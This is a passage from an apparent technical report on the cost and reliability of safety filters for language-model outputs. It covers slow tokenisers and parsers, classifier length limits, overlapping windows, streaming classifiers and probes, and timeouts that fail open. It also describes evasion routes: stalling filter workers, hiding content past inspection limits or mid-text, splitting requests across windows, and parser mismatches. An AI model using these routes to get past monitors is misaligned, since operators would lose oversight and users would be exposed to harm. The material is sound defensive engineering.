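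A heap is slower on short pieces, though. In the GPT-2 experiment, it raised the time for the opening 32 kilobytes of *Moby-Dick* from 7.01 to 9.25 milliseconds. Tokenisers therefore often switch methods according to length. Microsoft's tokeniser for .NET uses a heap only for pieces of more than 128 bytes (GitHub, *Add heap-based BPE merge path for large inputs*, 2026). The coding agent that wrote the change ran a benchmark in which the time for a 1,000-byte piece fell from 888 to 282 microseconds, while the memory allocated rose from 3.3 to 15.6 kilobytes.

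GitHub developed a linear-time method that reads the text from left to right. For each position, it stores only the last token of the text so far. A new token may follow a stored one only if tokenising their combined text from scratch gives the same two tokens. For "abacbb", the stored tokens at the first five positions are a, ab, a, ac and b. At the sixth, three tokens in the vocabulary match the end of the text, and the method uses this rule to choose among them.

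| Possible last token | Stored token before it | Result of merging the two from scratch | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | b | bb | no |
| bb | ac | acbb | no |
| acbb | ab | ab, acbb | yes |

The program stores acbb and later walks back from the end of the text to recover the full sequence, ab and acbb. It finds the possible tokens with the Aho–Corasick algorithm. The token list limits both the number of possible tokens at each position and the time each comparison takes, so the total work grows in proportion to *n*.

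GitHub compared its tokeniser with tiktoken and Hugging Face's tokeniser on random text, using one thread of a laptop. When the regex could split the text, GitHub's tokeniser was almost four times as fast as tiktoken and about ten times as fast as Hugging Face's. When the regex couldn't split the text, tiktoken's running time grew quadratically with the text's length, while Hugging Face's grew as *n* log *n* because it uses a heap. Tiktoken therefore had a worse worst case than Hugging Face's tokeniser, despite being faster on text that could be split. GitHub was testing its own product, but the different growth rates follow from the algorithms.

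The comparison predates a change to tiktoken, which now uses a heap for pieces of at least 100 bytes, according to *What Makes LLM Tokenization Slow?*. The latest release listed in *tiktoken 0.14.0* (Jain, 2026) dates from August 2026. The JavaScript version, js-tiktoken, may still take quadratic time. mikolalysenko (2024) proposed a heap for it and warned that attackers could stall services that use the library to check user input, but the proposal was still open in June 2026. A filter may depend on an old release or a port to another language, so operators should time the installed version on one long word.

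A filter that checks a reply as it arrives can be slow even with a fast tokeniser, because new characters can change earlier tokens. In GPT-2's tokeniser, " goldshi" takes two tokens and "re" takes one, but " goldshire" takes only two. A simple program therefore starts again from the beginning whenever more text arrives. If the longest reply arrives four characters at a time, the program must tokenise about 33 billion characters, which takes some 70 minutes at 7.9 million per second. GitHub's method avoids this because it can continue from the stored tokens. *Incremental BPE Tokenization*, a 2026 conference paper by Jiang and Gong, describes another method for streams, whose worst-case time per byte depends on the length of the longest token and not on the length of the text.

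### Python's HTML parser

A component that runs before the filter can get stuck, as happened with tool-call parsers in vLLM. Python's standard HTML parser, which a filter might use to extract a web page's visible text, had a similar flaw.

When HTMLParser reached the start of a tag or comment, it searched for the end. If there was none, it treated the opening characters as plain text, moved on to the next opening, and searched the rest of the page again. A page with many unfinished comments therefore took quadratic time to parse. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-6069* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 4.3 out of 10. Storchaka (2025), in *Fix quadratic complexity in processing special input in HTMLParser*, added tests that repeat an unfinished fragment 120,000 times or more. Each input took about an hour to parse before the fix and now takes a fraction of a second.

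The repaired parser follows the HTML5 standard. If a comment is still open at the end of the page, the parser treats everything after its opening as part of the comment, so it needs only one search. It ignores unfinished tags. The fix is in Python 3.13.6 and in updates to versions 3.10 to 3.12. It changed the parser's results on malformed pages, and a test of tag removal in the web framework Django began to fail. A filter that searches only the visible text may search less of a malformed page after the update.

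A second flaw affected pages that arrive in pieces, as they do when a filter checks a stream. Each time a piece arrived in the middle of an unfinished comment or tag, the parser reread all the text it had kept. If a reply of 512,000 characters began with an unclosed comment and arrived four characters at a time, the parser would read about 33 billion characters, which would take five and a half minutes at 100 million per second. OSV's *CVE-2026-15308* (2026) rates this flaw 8.7, though on a newer scale than the one used for the 4.3 above.

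Storchaka (2026), in *Fix quadratic complexity in incremental parsing in HTMLParser*, changed the parser so that after an unsuccessful search, it waits until the stored text has doubled in length before searching again. The searches cover 4, 8, then 16 characters, and so on, and together read at most about three times the length of the reply. At the end of July 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-15308* still listed the Python 3.13 package in the Linux distribution's current stable release as vulnerable.

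The waiting can delay a verdict. If a comment closes just after the parser has searched 100,000 characters of it, the parser won't detect the close until another 100,000 characters have arrived or the stream ends.

### Nested expansion and the "billion laughs"

XML, a format for structured documents, lets an author define an abbreviation, known as an entity, and use it inside other entities. The "billion laughs" document defines its first entity as the text "lol", its second as ten copies of the first, its third as ten copies of the second, and so on up to the tenth. The document's body contains only the tenth entity.

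Each level multiplies the text by ten, so nine levels above the first give 10⁹ copies of "lol". At three bytes each, the copies take up 3 gigabytes, although the document itself is smaller than a kilobyte. Any format that lets one part of a document refer to another, such as YAML, can have the same problem if the parser copies the text at each reference.

A limit on nesting depth stops this document but not a flatter one. Suppose an author defines one entity of 500,000 characters and refers to it 500,000 times. Each reference, such as `&a;`, takes three characters, so the document is about 2 million characters long and would fit in a long tool result. It expands to 250 billion characters with only one level of nesting.

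The filter therefore also needs a limit on expanded size. It can calculate that size without copying any text, because the length of each entity follows from the lengths of the entities inside it. For the billion laughs attack, the filter needs only nine multiplications by ten to reject the document before it fills any memory. An operator can also forbid entity definitions entirely, but the filter would then reject some technical manuals and drawings that use them legitimately.

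Depth limits are still useful for formats without abbreviations, such as JSON. Many parsers call themselves for each nested bracket, and each call takes some memory from a fixed reserve. If a call needs 100 bytes and the reserve is 8 megabytes, 80,000 opening brackets are enough to crash the parser. A limit of 100 levels accepts almost all ordinary data but would reject some legitimate outputs, such as a compiler's description of a long formula, in which every operation can add a level.

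### Giving the filter and the recipient the same text

A parser that finishes quickly can still give the filter a different text from the one the recipient will use. A JSON object might contain the name "command" twice, first with the value "list" and then with "delete". Some parsers keep the first value and others the last, so a filter could approve "list" while the tool carries out "delete". Similarly, browsers accept `--!>` as the end of an HTML comment, but a parser that recognises only `-->` treats the text that follows as part of the comment, even though the browser displays it.

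The safest arrangement is to parse the output once, check the result, and pass that same result to the recipient, which also avoids a second parse. If the recipient needs text, the program can generate it from the parsed data, so that only one interpretation remains.

Rewriting can alter honest outputs by changing spacing, removing comments or repairing broken markup that a user had asked to see as an example. It also invalidates a digital signature computed over the original text, and some parsers round very large numbers. For program code and signed documents, an operator may prefer to pass on the original and reject anything ambiguous, such as JSON with a repeated name. This preserves accepted documents exactly but blocks some that the recipient could have read without trouble.

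## Classifiers on long outputs: length limits, windows and streaming

Once the filter has decoded and tokenised a text, a classifier can look for harmful content that doesn't match a fixed pattern. But reading a long text all at once takes a lot of compute, and many classifiers miss harmful passages even in texts well within their length limit. An operator can instead split the text into windows or check it while the model is still writing. Both methods take less compute, but the classifier then makes many decisions about each output, any of which can be a false alarm.

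### Why classifiers have a maximum length

Most current classifiers are transformers, the same type of neural network as the language models they check. A transformer processes each token by comparing it with every earlier token to identify which ones affect its meaning. This step, called attention, involves about 500,000 pairs of tokens in a text of 1,000 tokens and 5 billion in a text of 100,000, so the computation it requires grows quadratically with the text's length.

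The rest of the computation grows linearly with the number of tokens. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, estimates it at about 8 billion operations per token for a model with 4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. If such a model has 32 layers and represents each token by 2,560 numbers, which is typical for its size, attention takes about 330,000 operations per pair of tokens.

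| Length of text | Attention (trillion operations) | Everything else (trillion operations) | Attention's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 0.04 | 4.1 | 1% |
| 10,000 tokens | 16 | 80 | 17% |
| 100,000 tokens | 1,600 | 800 | 67% |
| 922,000 tokens | 139,000 | 7,400 | 95% |

Attention takes up little of a classifier's computation on a short message, but nearly all of it on a tool result that fills GPT-6 Astra's input. The classifier must also keep intermediate results for every token in memory. If it was trained only on short texts, it may handle positions far into a long one badly.

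### Rejecting, truncating, skipping and splitting

The simplest way to handle a text that exceeds the limit is to reject it. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* describes a preview service that detects prompt injection, accepts 10,000 characters per call and returns an error for anything longer. Protect AI's *Token Limit Scanner* flags any prompt with more tokens than the operator allows. It counts tokens with tiktoken, and an old version of tiktoken could make the check slow on one very long word. Rejection lets no unchecked text through, but a limit of 10,000 characters would block any reply longer than about 2 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's maximum.

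Truncation can remove the part of the text that the classifier should judge. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examines a filter that compares a language model's internal state after reading a text with the states stored for reference examples. In one test, each input contained a source passage followed by a question and an answer, and the filter had to check the answer against the passage. A limit of 256 tokens cut off the question and answer in more than 60 per cent of inputs between 257 and 1,000 tokens and in all longer ones, so the filter classified those inputs without the answers it was meant to check.

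Google Cloud's Model Armor is a hosted service that screens prompts and responses. According to Google Cloud, it returns MATCH_FOUND if any of its filters finds a match, whatever the text's length. If none does, it returns NO_MATCH_FOUND for text within the length limit and EXECUTION_SKIPPED for longer text. An application that blocks only on MATCH_FOUND will therefore let through over-long text in which no filter found a match. In the past, accuracy fell beyond the limit and the service returned no error, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*.

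Splitting is the only option that covers the whole text without blocking long replies. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* tells callers to split texts of more than 10,000 characters themselves. API7's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes a gateway that splits the text for them and sends the pieces one after another. The gateway does not cap the number of pieces, and its time limit applies to each call, not to the whole check. The longest reply from GPT-6 Astra needs 52 calls, and the longest tool result the model accepts needs 370. If each call takes 0.2 seconds, these checks take about 10 and 74 seconds.

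| Filter | Limit | Approximate characters | Share of the longest reply | Beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNNGuard, as audited | 256 tokens | 1,000 | 0.2% | truncates |
| Azure text analysis | 10,000 characters | 10,000 | 2% | caller must split |
| Azure Prompt Shields, preview | 10,000 characters | 10,000 | 2% | returns an error |
| API7's gateway to Azure | 10,000 characters per call | no overall limit | 100% | splits |
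| Model Armor, prompt injection | 10,000 or 65,536 tokens | 40,000 or 262,000 | 8% or 51% | reports a skip unless it finds a match |
| Model Armor, sensitive data | 130,000 tokens | 520,000 | 100% | reports a skip unless it finds a match |
| Protect AI's scanner | set by the operator | – | – | flags the text |

The two figures for prompt injection come from different versions of the documentation. The higher figure, from Google Cloud, also applies to the filters for child sexual abuse material and harmful content in general. An operator should confirm the limit by sending the service a harmless text of known length and checking which result it returns.

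### Accuracy falls before the limit

Even a classifier that accepts a long text may not judge it well. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 13 open classifiers, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting. They took short texts that earlier benchmarks had labelled safe or unsafe and surrounded them with neutral Wikipedia passages, up to a total of 32,768 words. The extra text should not change a classifier's verdict. The table shows recall, the percentage of unsafe texts that a classifier catches, for some of the classifiers.

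| Classifier | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 16,384 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84 | 82 | 81 | 79 | 69 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92 | 89 | 87 | 74 | 50 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 88 | 85 | 80 | 63 | 33 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, strict | 85 | 80 | 69 | 28 | 18 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 56 | 25 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86 | 76 | 14 | 2 | 0.1 |

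Average recall across all fifteen configurations fell from 73 to 23 per cent, while verdicts on safe texts changed by about one percentage point on average. WildGuard would rank slightly above GPT-OSS-SafeGuard in a test of short texts, but it is nearly useless on long ones.

Some of WildGuard's failures were missing verdicts. On the longest texts, about 40 per cent of its answers did not follow the required format, and Chen and colleagues counted these as wrong. A system that fails closed would block those texts, so it would catch more unsafe outputs than the table shows but also block many safe ones.

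To separate the effect of length from that of the neutral text, the researchers also filled entire inputs with copies of the same unsafe text. Recall then fell from 85 to 68 per cent, compared with 76 to 25 per cent with Wikipedia filler. Most of the loss therefore comes from dilution, where the unsafe text makes up a smaller share of the input. In six classifiers that the researchers examined internally, the share of attention on the unsafe passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level as the input grew. When the researchers showed these classifiers only the unsafe passage, recall on long inputs rose from 48 to 70 per cent. Showing them only the same amount of randomly chosen filler cut recall to 24 per cent.

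Classifiers also caught an unsafe passage more often when it was at the beginning or end of a prompt than in the middle, by as much as 31 percentage points for prompts of 16,384 words. A filter that reads only the two ends of a long text would skip the middle, where classifiers are already weakest.

These tests used artificial combinations, and a model that writes a long harmful reply may return to the subject throughout, which would make the reply easier to detect. But recall also fell when the filler was real conversations, program code or Chinese text. An agent's tool results often resemble the test, with one hostile instruction in a long and otherwise ordinary page.

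### Covering the text with windows

Windows make the unsafe passage a larger share of the classifier's input. Chen and colleagues evaluated the six classifiers using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flagged texts that are truly unsafe). Splitting 32,768-word texts into 256-word windows raised the average score from 40 to 78 out of 100. It did not improve the score for 256-word texts, so short texts can go to the classifier whole.

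If windows do not overlap, a boundary can split a harmful sentence. Operators can avoid this by starting each window before the previous one ends. With window length *L* and overlap *O*, each window starts *L* − *O* tokens after the previous one. Any passage of up to *O* + 1 tokens then fits entirely within at least one window.

To see why, take the last window that starts at or before the passage. The passage begins at most *L* − *O* − 1 tokens after that window starts, since otherwise the next window would also start at or before the passage. The window therefore has at least *O* + 1 tokens left, counting the passage's first token. The guarantee also holds near the end of the text, where the last window may be shorter.

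The first window covers *L* tokens, and each later window adds *L* − *O* new tokens. With *L* = 512 and *O* = 128, a text of 100,000 tokens has 99,488 left after the first window. Each later window adds 384 tokens, so the rest takes 259.1 windows, rounded up to 260, for a total of 261.

| Overlap | Windows | Tokens read | Longest passage sure to fit in one window | False alarms per output at 0.1% per window, if independent |
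|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 196 | 100,000 | 1 token | 18% |
| 128 | 261 | 133,280 | 129 tokens | 23% |
| 256 | 390 | 199,584 | 257 tokens | 32% |
| 384 | 779 | 398,752 | 385 tokens | 54% |

With an overlap of 128 tokens, the classifier reads a third more tokens than the text contains, but it compares 34 million pairs instead of 5 billion. For the model assumed earlier, total computation falls from about 2,400 trillion operations to 1,100 trillion. The second figure is somewhat higher in practice, because many classifiers need their instructions repeated with every window. Several machines can also process the windows in parallel.

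### How false alarms add up

If each window gives a false alarm with probability *p*, independently of the others, a harmless output with *N* windows passes with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The last column of the table comes from this formula. For *p* = 0.001 and *N* = 261, about 77 per cent of harmless outputs pass and the filter blocks the other 23 per cent. A tool result of 922,000 tokens needs 2,401 windows, and at the same *p* the filter would block 91 per cent of harmless results of that length.

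To keep false alarms to 1 per cent of harmless 100,000-token outputs, each split into 261 windows, the operator needs a false-alarm rate per window of 1 − 0.99^(1/261), or about 0.00385 per cent, which is one in 26,000 windows. Raising the score at which the classifier blocks lowers the rate, but the classifier then misses more harmful passages. Estimating such a low rate takes a lot of harmless text, because a sample of 26,000 windows would contain only one false alarm on average.

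However, windows from the same output aren't independent, because they share an author, a subject and often a style. If a chemistry lesson causes a false alarm in one window, it's likely to cause others, whereas a cookery page may cause none. Overlapping windows also share some of the same words. False alarms therefore cluster in fewer outputs than the formula predicts. Chen and colleagues measured false alarms on safe texts split into non-overlapping 512-word windows.

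| Windows per text | Measured false alarms | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 17% | 26% |
| 8 | 22% | 71% |
| 32 | 30% | 99% |
| 64 | 35% | over 99.9% |

These results probably understate the increase. The safe texts came from safety benchmarks, which include many borderline cases, but the filler around them was unusually harmless. The researchers had first run the filler through several classifiers and removed every passage that any of them flagged, so most of the added windows were unlikely to cause a false alarm. Ordinary long outputs aren't screened this way, so an operator should measure the false-alarm rate on complete harmless outputs of the lengths the filter will handle.

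Smaller windows gave more false alarms. With 64-word windows, the rate on the longest texts reached 75 per cent. Windows can therefore be too small as well as too large, and Chen and colleagues found that the best size varied with the classifier and the length of the text.

### Cloudflare's change of inspection size

A web application firewall has the same problem when it inspects more of each request. Until December 2025, Cloudflare's firewall read at most the first 128 KB of a request's body, and less for customers on cheaper plans. According to Cloudflare's *Increased WAF payload limit for all plans* (2025), the company raised the limit to 1 MB for everyone on 5 December to detect attacks on a newly discovered flaw in React, a library for building websites. React commonly accepts requests of up to 1 MB by default, so an attacker could place hostile data beyond the part the firewall read.

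Cloudflare soon reversed the change for paying customers because false positives had surged, especially in two of its standard sets of rules (*Updating the WAF maximum payload values*, 2025). The limit went back to 128 KB for the most expensive plan and 8 KB for the two below it. Free plans kept the 1 MB limit because their false positives had not risen, so they now have the most thorough inspection by default. Paying customers can ask for the higher limit.

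The company doesn't explain why free and paid plans differed. Paying customers may send longer or more varied requests, in which case a limit that suits one group could cause many false alarms for another. The rules were still as accurate on short requests, but they were running on more text, which gave them more chances to match by accident. Operators who switch a safety filter from checking the first window to checking all of them can expect the same effect, and should have a corrected threshold ready beforehand.

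### What is lost between windows

A classifier that reads windows separately can't use information from the beginning of an output to judge text at the end. Suppose a coding assistant mentions early in a long reply that a database called "orders" serves live customers. Several thousand tokens later, it gives a command that empties "orders". The first window contains no command, and the later one doesn't show whether the database is live or a test copy. A larger overlap won't help unless a single window includes both the early statement and the command.

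Missing context can also cause false alarms. A window may contain a threatening letter but not the opening sentence that identifies it as evidence in a court case.

Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this weakness to get past Anthropic's earlier classifiers. Some spread a harmful request through a larger text, and others had the model write its answer in a form that made sense only alongside the question. These methods also made the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, two of them reduced its accuracy from 74 per cent to 32 and 49 per cent. This loss of capability protects against some misuse, but it varied too much between methods for an operator to rely on it.

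The researchers' main remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the model's answer together with the user's request. In tests by people trying to defeat the system, it had fewer than half as many serious failures per attempt as a pair of classifiers that read the request and the answer separately. An operator who must use windows can attach the user's request to each one if the request is short. A second classifier could also read summaries of all the windows together, although a summary may omit the detail that matters.

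### Checking a reply while the model writes it

An operator who streams replies has to decide how often to run the filter and whether to show text before each check finishes. A filter that checks a 100,000-token reply after every 200 new tokens runs 500 times, and the total amount it reads depends on how much earlier text it rereads at each check.

| What the classifier reads at each check | Total tokens read | Earlier text it can use |
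|---|---|---|
| The entire reply so far | 25,050,000 | all |
| The latest 512 tokens | about 256,000 | the latest 312 tokens before the new ones |
| The 200 new tokens, with stored state | 100,000 | whatever the state preserves |

A filter that rereads the whole reply after every 200 new tokens reads 200 tokens, then 400, then 600, and so on up to 100,000 for a 100,000-token reply. It can also fall behind the model. A model that writes 50 tokens per second produces 200 tokens in four seconds. A classifier that reads 10,000 tokens per second needs more than four seconds to reread a reply longer than 40,000 tokens, so new text arrives faster than the filter can check it.

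A classifier can avoid rereading earlier text by keeping state. A transformer can store its intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuse them when it processes new ones. It still compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the total attention computation grows quadratically with the length of the reply, and the stored results need more memory as the reply grows. A classifier that keeps only a fixed-size summary uses constant memory but may lose details.

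In this example, if the application holds back each group of tokens until the filter approves it, the user sees every passage at least four seconds late. If the application shows the text first, the user may read up to 200 harmful tokens, plus any that arrive during the check. Checking smaller groups shortens both the delay and the exposed passage, but requires more checks. The application should always wait for approval before sending a command to a tool, because removing the command from the screen doesn't undo its effects.

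In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested a compromise with a buffer of 40 tokens. When their classifier detected harmful text, the system went back and had the model try again, up to five times. On prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the share that another model judged safe rose from 47.5 to 85.7 per cent. Users would have waited for 70 additional tokens on average, or 1.4 seconds at 50 tokens per second. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the safe share rose from 43.8 to only 72 per cent, and the average wait was 101 tokens.

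### Judging an unfinished text

A streaming classifier has to classify text before the sentence is complete. This makes training difficult, because a label usually applies to a complete reply. If a long answer becomes harmful only in its last paragraph, the label "unsafe" is wrong for all the text before that paragraph.

To find the point where a reply becomes unsafe, Zhao and colleagues cut each training example off after every token and had several language models continue it. They marked a token as the start of the unsafe part if at least 85 per cent of the continuations from that point were unsafe or controversial, and another model judged the text up to that point unsafe on its own. The second condition is necessary because models can continue a harmless opening in a harmful way.

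The classifier Qwen3Guard-Stream labels each new token safe, controversial or unsafe without reprocessing the earlier ones. Its running time grew almost in proportion to the length of the reply. The researchers compared it with their ordinary classifier, Qwen3Guard-Gen, which they reran on the entire reply so far after every 32 tokens. For a reply of 100,000 tokens, rerunning the classifier this way would mean processing about 156 million tokens in total.

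The streaming version was about two points less accurate on average across standard benchmarks. In 86 per cent of 813 replies, it first flagged unsafe content in the sentence that human annotators had chosen. It did worse on replies that included the model's reasoning, detecting unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67 per cent of cases. These figures may not hold for very long texts. Although the computation it needs per token hardly rises with length, its recall fell from 85 to 18 per cent in the tests with Wikipedia filler described above.

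Checking every token also gives a classifier more chances to raise a false alarm. *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes the usual rule for streaming classifiers, under which a single alarm makes the whole reply unsafe. To keep false alarms to 1 per cent of 100,000-token replies, a classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one token in 10 million, if its decisions were independent. Qwen3Guard-Stream therefore raises an alarm only when it has flagged two tokens in a row. This removes isolated errors, but an error on one token often comes with an error on the next because neighbouring tokens share almost all their context.

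### Anthropic's streaming classifiers

Anthropic's first system of this kind used one classifier for the user's request and another for the reply. The second scored the reply token by token and stopped the model as soon as the score passed a threshold. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, summarises Anthropic's results. On 10,000 artificial attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, the success rate fell from 86 to 4.4 per cent. The refusal rate for real users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model.

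That cost is an estimate for average traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) sampled 1,000 real requests and replies, calculated their average length, and assumed that the classifiers read complete replies instead of a stream. The figure is useful for budgeting, but it is little help in estimating how long it takes to check one exceptionally long reply.

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute required in several steps. Their exchange classifier checked new tokens in batches and stored the results for earlier ones. It was more robust than the old system but used 50 per cent more compute, so they put a classifier that needed less compute in front of it. This first classifier screened all traffic and passed on about 10 per cent for further checks.

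In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. The main model computes a list of numbers for each token as it writes, and the probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up to get a harm score. In the researchers' example of a model with 46 layers, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, about 21,000 times fewer than the small separate classifier discussed earlier. The probe needs access to the model's internals, so an operator who uses someone else's model through an online service can't add one.

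A single high score should not stop a reply, so the probe uses a moving average. Each new value is a weighted mean of the latest token's score and the previous average, so the filter stores only one number between tokens. But an average can miss a harmful passage of only a few tokens, such as a password. Pattern matching is better suited to passwords that have a recognisable form.

During training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens and gave the most weight to the positions where it was most confident of harm. This let the probe rate a harmless opening as harmless even if the reply later became harmful. They heavily penalized a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless reply, because in use it would cut the reply off.

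| System | Cost relative to the earlier system | Serious failures found | Attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and follows from the design. The evidence that the last system is also the most robust is weaker. At the previous version's failure rate, testers would be expected to find between one and two serious failures in 198,000 attempts, so finding one doesn't establish an improvement. However, in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, the researchers found no single method that obtained detailed answers to all eight target questions. The last system refused slightly more real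 requests than the two versions before it.

These figures don't measure how the probe performs on the longest outputs. When Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with classifiers, they limited the texts to 20,000 tokens, less than a sixth of the length of the longest reply from GPT-6 Astra. A probe uses the same compute per token at any length, but whether it stays as accurate on longer texts has to be tested.

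The low average compute use also depends on the traffic. The probe normally passes about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier. If an attacker sent only texts that looked suspicious, that classifier would process about 18 times its usual load. Since it accounts for nearly all the compute, the total would rise from 3.5 to about 64 per cent of the earlier system's. An operator who has bought capacity only for average traffic would then face a growing queue.

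## Time limits and what happens when there is no verdict

Patterns, parsers and classifiers can all run longer than expected, so an operator needs a way to stop a check that takes too long. A stopped check returns no verdict, so the operator has to decide beforehand what the system will do with the output in that case.

### Limits inside the matcher

.NET and Ruby let a program set a maximum time for a regular expression match. The engine periodically checks whether the time is up. If it is, the engine abandons the match and raises an exception, which other code has to handle. Neither .NET nor Ruby sets a limit by default.

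PHP limits the number of operations the matcher may perform. According to Bhuiyan and colleagues, one setting limits how often the matcher may backtrack and another limits how deeply its attempts may nest. The default backtracking limit is one million. PHP's matching function returns 1 for a match, 0 for no match, and `false` when the matcher reaches a limit. An ordinary `if` statement treats 0 and `false` alike, so a filter that blocks text "if the pattern matches" lets the text through when the matcher reaches a limit. PHP's function for replacing text returns an empty value instead, so a filter that blacks out telephone numbers may show the user a blank reply.

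Perl limits some complex repetitions. When a match exceeds the limit, the engine issues a warning only if the developer has switched warnings on, then continues as though the item could not repeat any further. The program may then receive an ordinary "no match".

An exception is harder to overlook, but filter code often catches any error from a pattern, logs it and moves on to the next pattern, so that one faulty pattern can't stop the service. If a pattern times out and no other pattern matches, such code returns "allow". It's safer for the checking function to return "match", "no match" or "no verdict" for each pattern, and for the filter to allow a text only if every pattern on the deny list returned "no match".

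The whole check can also run too long even if each match has a time limit. With 500 patterns and a limit of one second each, matching can take more than eight minutes, on top of the time for decoding and tokenising. An operator can avoid this by setting a single deadline when the output arrives and giving each step only the time that remains.

### Stopping a separate process

Python's standard matcher has no limit of either sort. Developers often try to add a time limit by running the match in a thread, a separate line of execution within the same program, and waiting at most a second for the result. But Python can't kill a thread whose match runs too long. In the standard version of Python, the matcher also holds a lock that keeps the program's other Python code from running, so the code that enforces the deadline may not run until the match ends. On Unix systems an alarm signal can interrupt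 a match, but only in the program's main thread, where servers seldom run their checks.

The dependable method is to run the check in a separate process. The main program sends the text to that process and waits for a result. If none arrives by the deadline, it has the operating system kill the process, which works whatever the matcher is doing. The same method works for HTML parsers, tokenisers and any other library without built-in limits. It also contains crashes, because a parser that runs out of memory crashes only its own process.

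After the process is killed, the main program has no answer, and it can handle that incorrectly too. For example, if the code starts with an empty list of violations and adds whatever the process reports, the list stays empty when the process reports nothing, just as it would for a harmless text.

| Method | Example | When the limit takes effect | What the caller receives | How it turns into "no match" |
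|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit in the engine | .NET, Ruby | when the engine next checks the clock | an exception | a handler logs the error and continues |
| Step budget | PHP | when the count reaches the cap | `false` | the code treats `false` like 0 |
| Cap on repetitions | Perl | when an item repeats too often | possibly a warning | the engine may report "no match" itself |
| Separate process | Python | when the operating system kills the process | no answer | an empty list looks like a clean result |

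Starting a Python process takes perhaps tens of milliseconds, but loading a classifier into it can take seconds. Operators therefore keep several processes running and replace only those they have killed. If a replacement takes five seconds to load and an attacker stalls one process every second, five processes are missing at any moment. Pattern matching should run in separate, small processes that the operator can replace quickly without reloading a classifier.

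### Why elapsed time depends on load

Elapsed time includes the time a check spends waiting for a processor. Suppose checking a harmless text takes 40 milliseconds of processor time and the limit is 100 milliseconds of elapsed time. On an idle machine, the check finishes within the limit. If five such checks share one processor equally, each would take 200 milliseconds, so all five time out. An attacker can thus make other people's checks fail by keeping the machine busy. Engineers who investigate later may run the same texts on an idle machine and find nothing wrong.

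A limit on processor time, which Cloudflare's firewall had until engineers removed it in 2019, doesn't count time spent waiting. But the result still depends on the machine's speed. A step budget avoids this problem because the same version of an engine takes the same number of steps on the same pattern and text on any machine.

A fixed step budget can't suit both short and long texts. With `^a*a*$`, a budget of one million attempts usefully stops the match on 1,413 a's followed by a b, after about 10 milliseconds at 100 million attempts per second. But a linear-time match with a pattern of size 50 may need 25.6 million steps for the longest reply from GPT-6 Astra, so the same budget would also stop a harmless check. Bhuiyan and colleagues criticise resource limits in regex engines for this reason, saying they are often too coarse for complex patterns and large data sets.

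A step budget that grows with the length of the text works better. At 100 steps per character, the longest reply gets 51.2 million steps, which is twice what the linear match needs and takes about half a second. The pattern behind the Stack Overflow outage takes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 checks on *n* spaces, which exceeds 100*n* once *n* reaches 200. On the 20,000 spaces in the post, the matcher would have stopped after 2 million checks, or 0.02 seconds instead of two seconds. ByteChef similarly caps the number of characters the matcher may read, although its documentation doesn't tie the cap to the length of the text.

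The operator can measure a filter's steps by counting the tokens a classifier reads, or the tokens a reasoning model reads and writes. Any step budget still needs a generous limit on elapsed time as a backup, because a call to a hosted service can hang without taking any steps on the operator's machine.

### How a few slow checks delay everyone

A time limit stops any single check from running forever, but an attacker can still exploit a long limit. Suppose a filter has a ten-second limit and four workers, the same number as the Red Hat component with the flaw CVE-2026-15154. Checks on harmless outputs take 10 milliseconds each and arrive at 100 per second, so they keep one of the four workers busy on average.

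Four texts that reach the time limit occupy all four workers for ten seconds, while 1,000 harmless requests join the queue. If the attack stops there, the workers clear the queue in a little over three seconds, because they can handle 400 requests per second and only 100 arrive. But if four more hostile texts arrive every ten seconds, the filter needs five workers and has only four. The waiting time then grows by 15 seconds every minute, even though the attacker sends fewer than one request in 200.

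| Time limit per check | Hostile checks needed to occupy four workers for a minute |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 24 |
| 1 second | 240 |
| 0.1 seconds | 2,400 |

A shorter limit makes the attack require more resources, but it also stops some checks of long, legitimate texts before they finish. At 0.1 seconds, the linear match above would time out on the longest reply, which takes 0.25 seconds.

The delay affects safety as well as convenience. If the application waits at most two seconds for each verdict, requests stuck in the queue get none, even though their texts are easy to check. In a system that fails open, an attacker can stall the workers with one set of texts and then send a harmful request, which needs no unusual structure, during the delay. The filter should at least discard queued checks once their deadlines have passed, so that workers don't spend time on verdicts that would arrive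 too late to use.

Separate queues limit how far the delay spreads. Sorting checks by the time they take is more robust than sorting texts by length, because exponential patterns can stall on fifty characters. Every check starts in a fast queue with a limit of, say, 50 milliseconds, and any check that exceeds it moves to a slow queue. If three workers serve the fast queue and harmless traffic needs one of them, an attacker has to send 40 hostile texts per second to use up the other two. A fourth worker handles the slow queue, where harmless long texts may still wait behind hostile ones.

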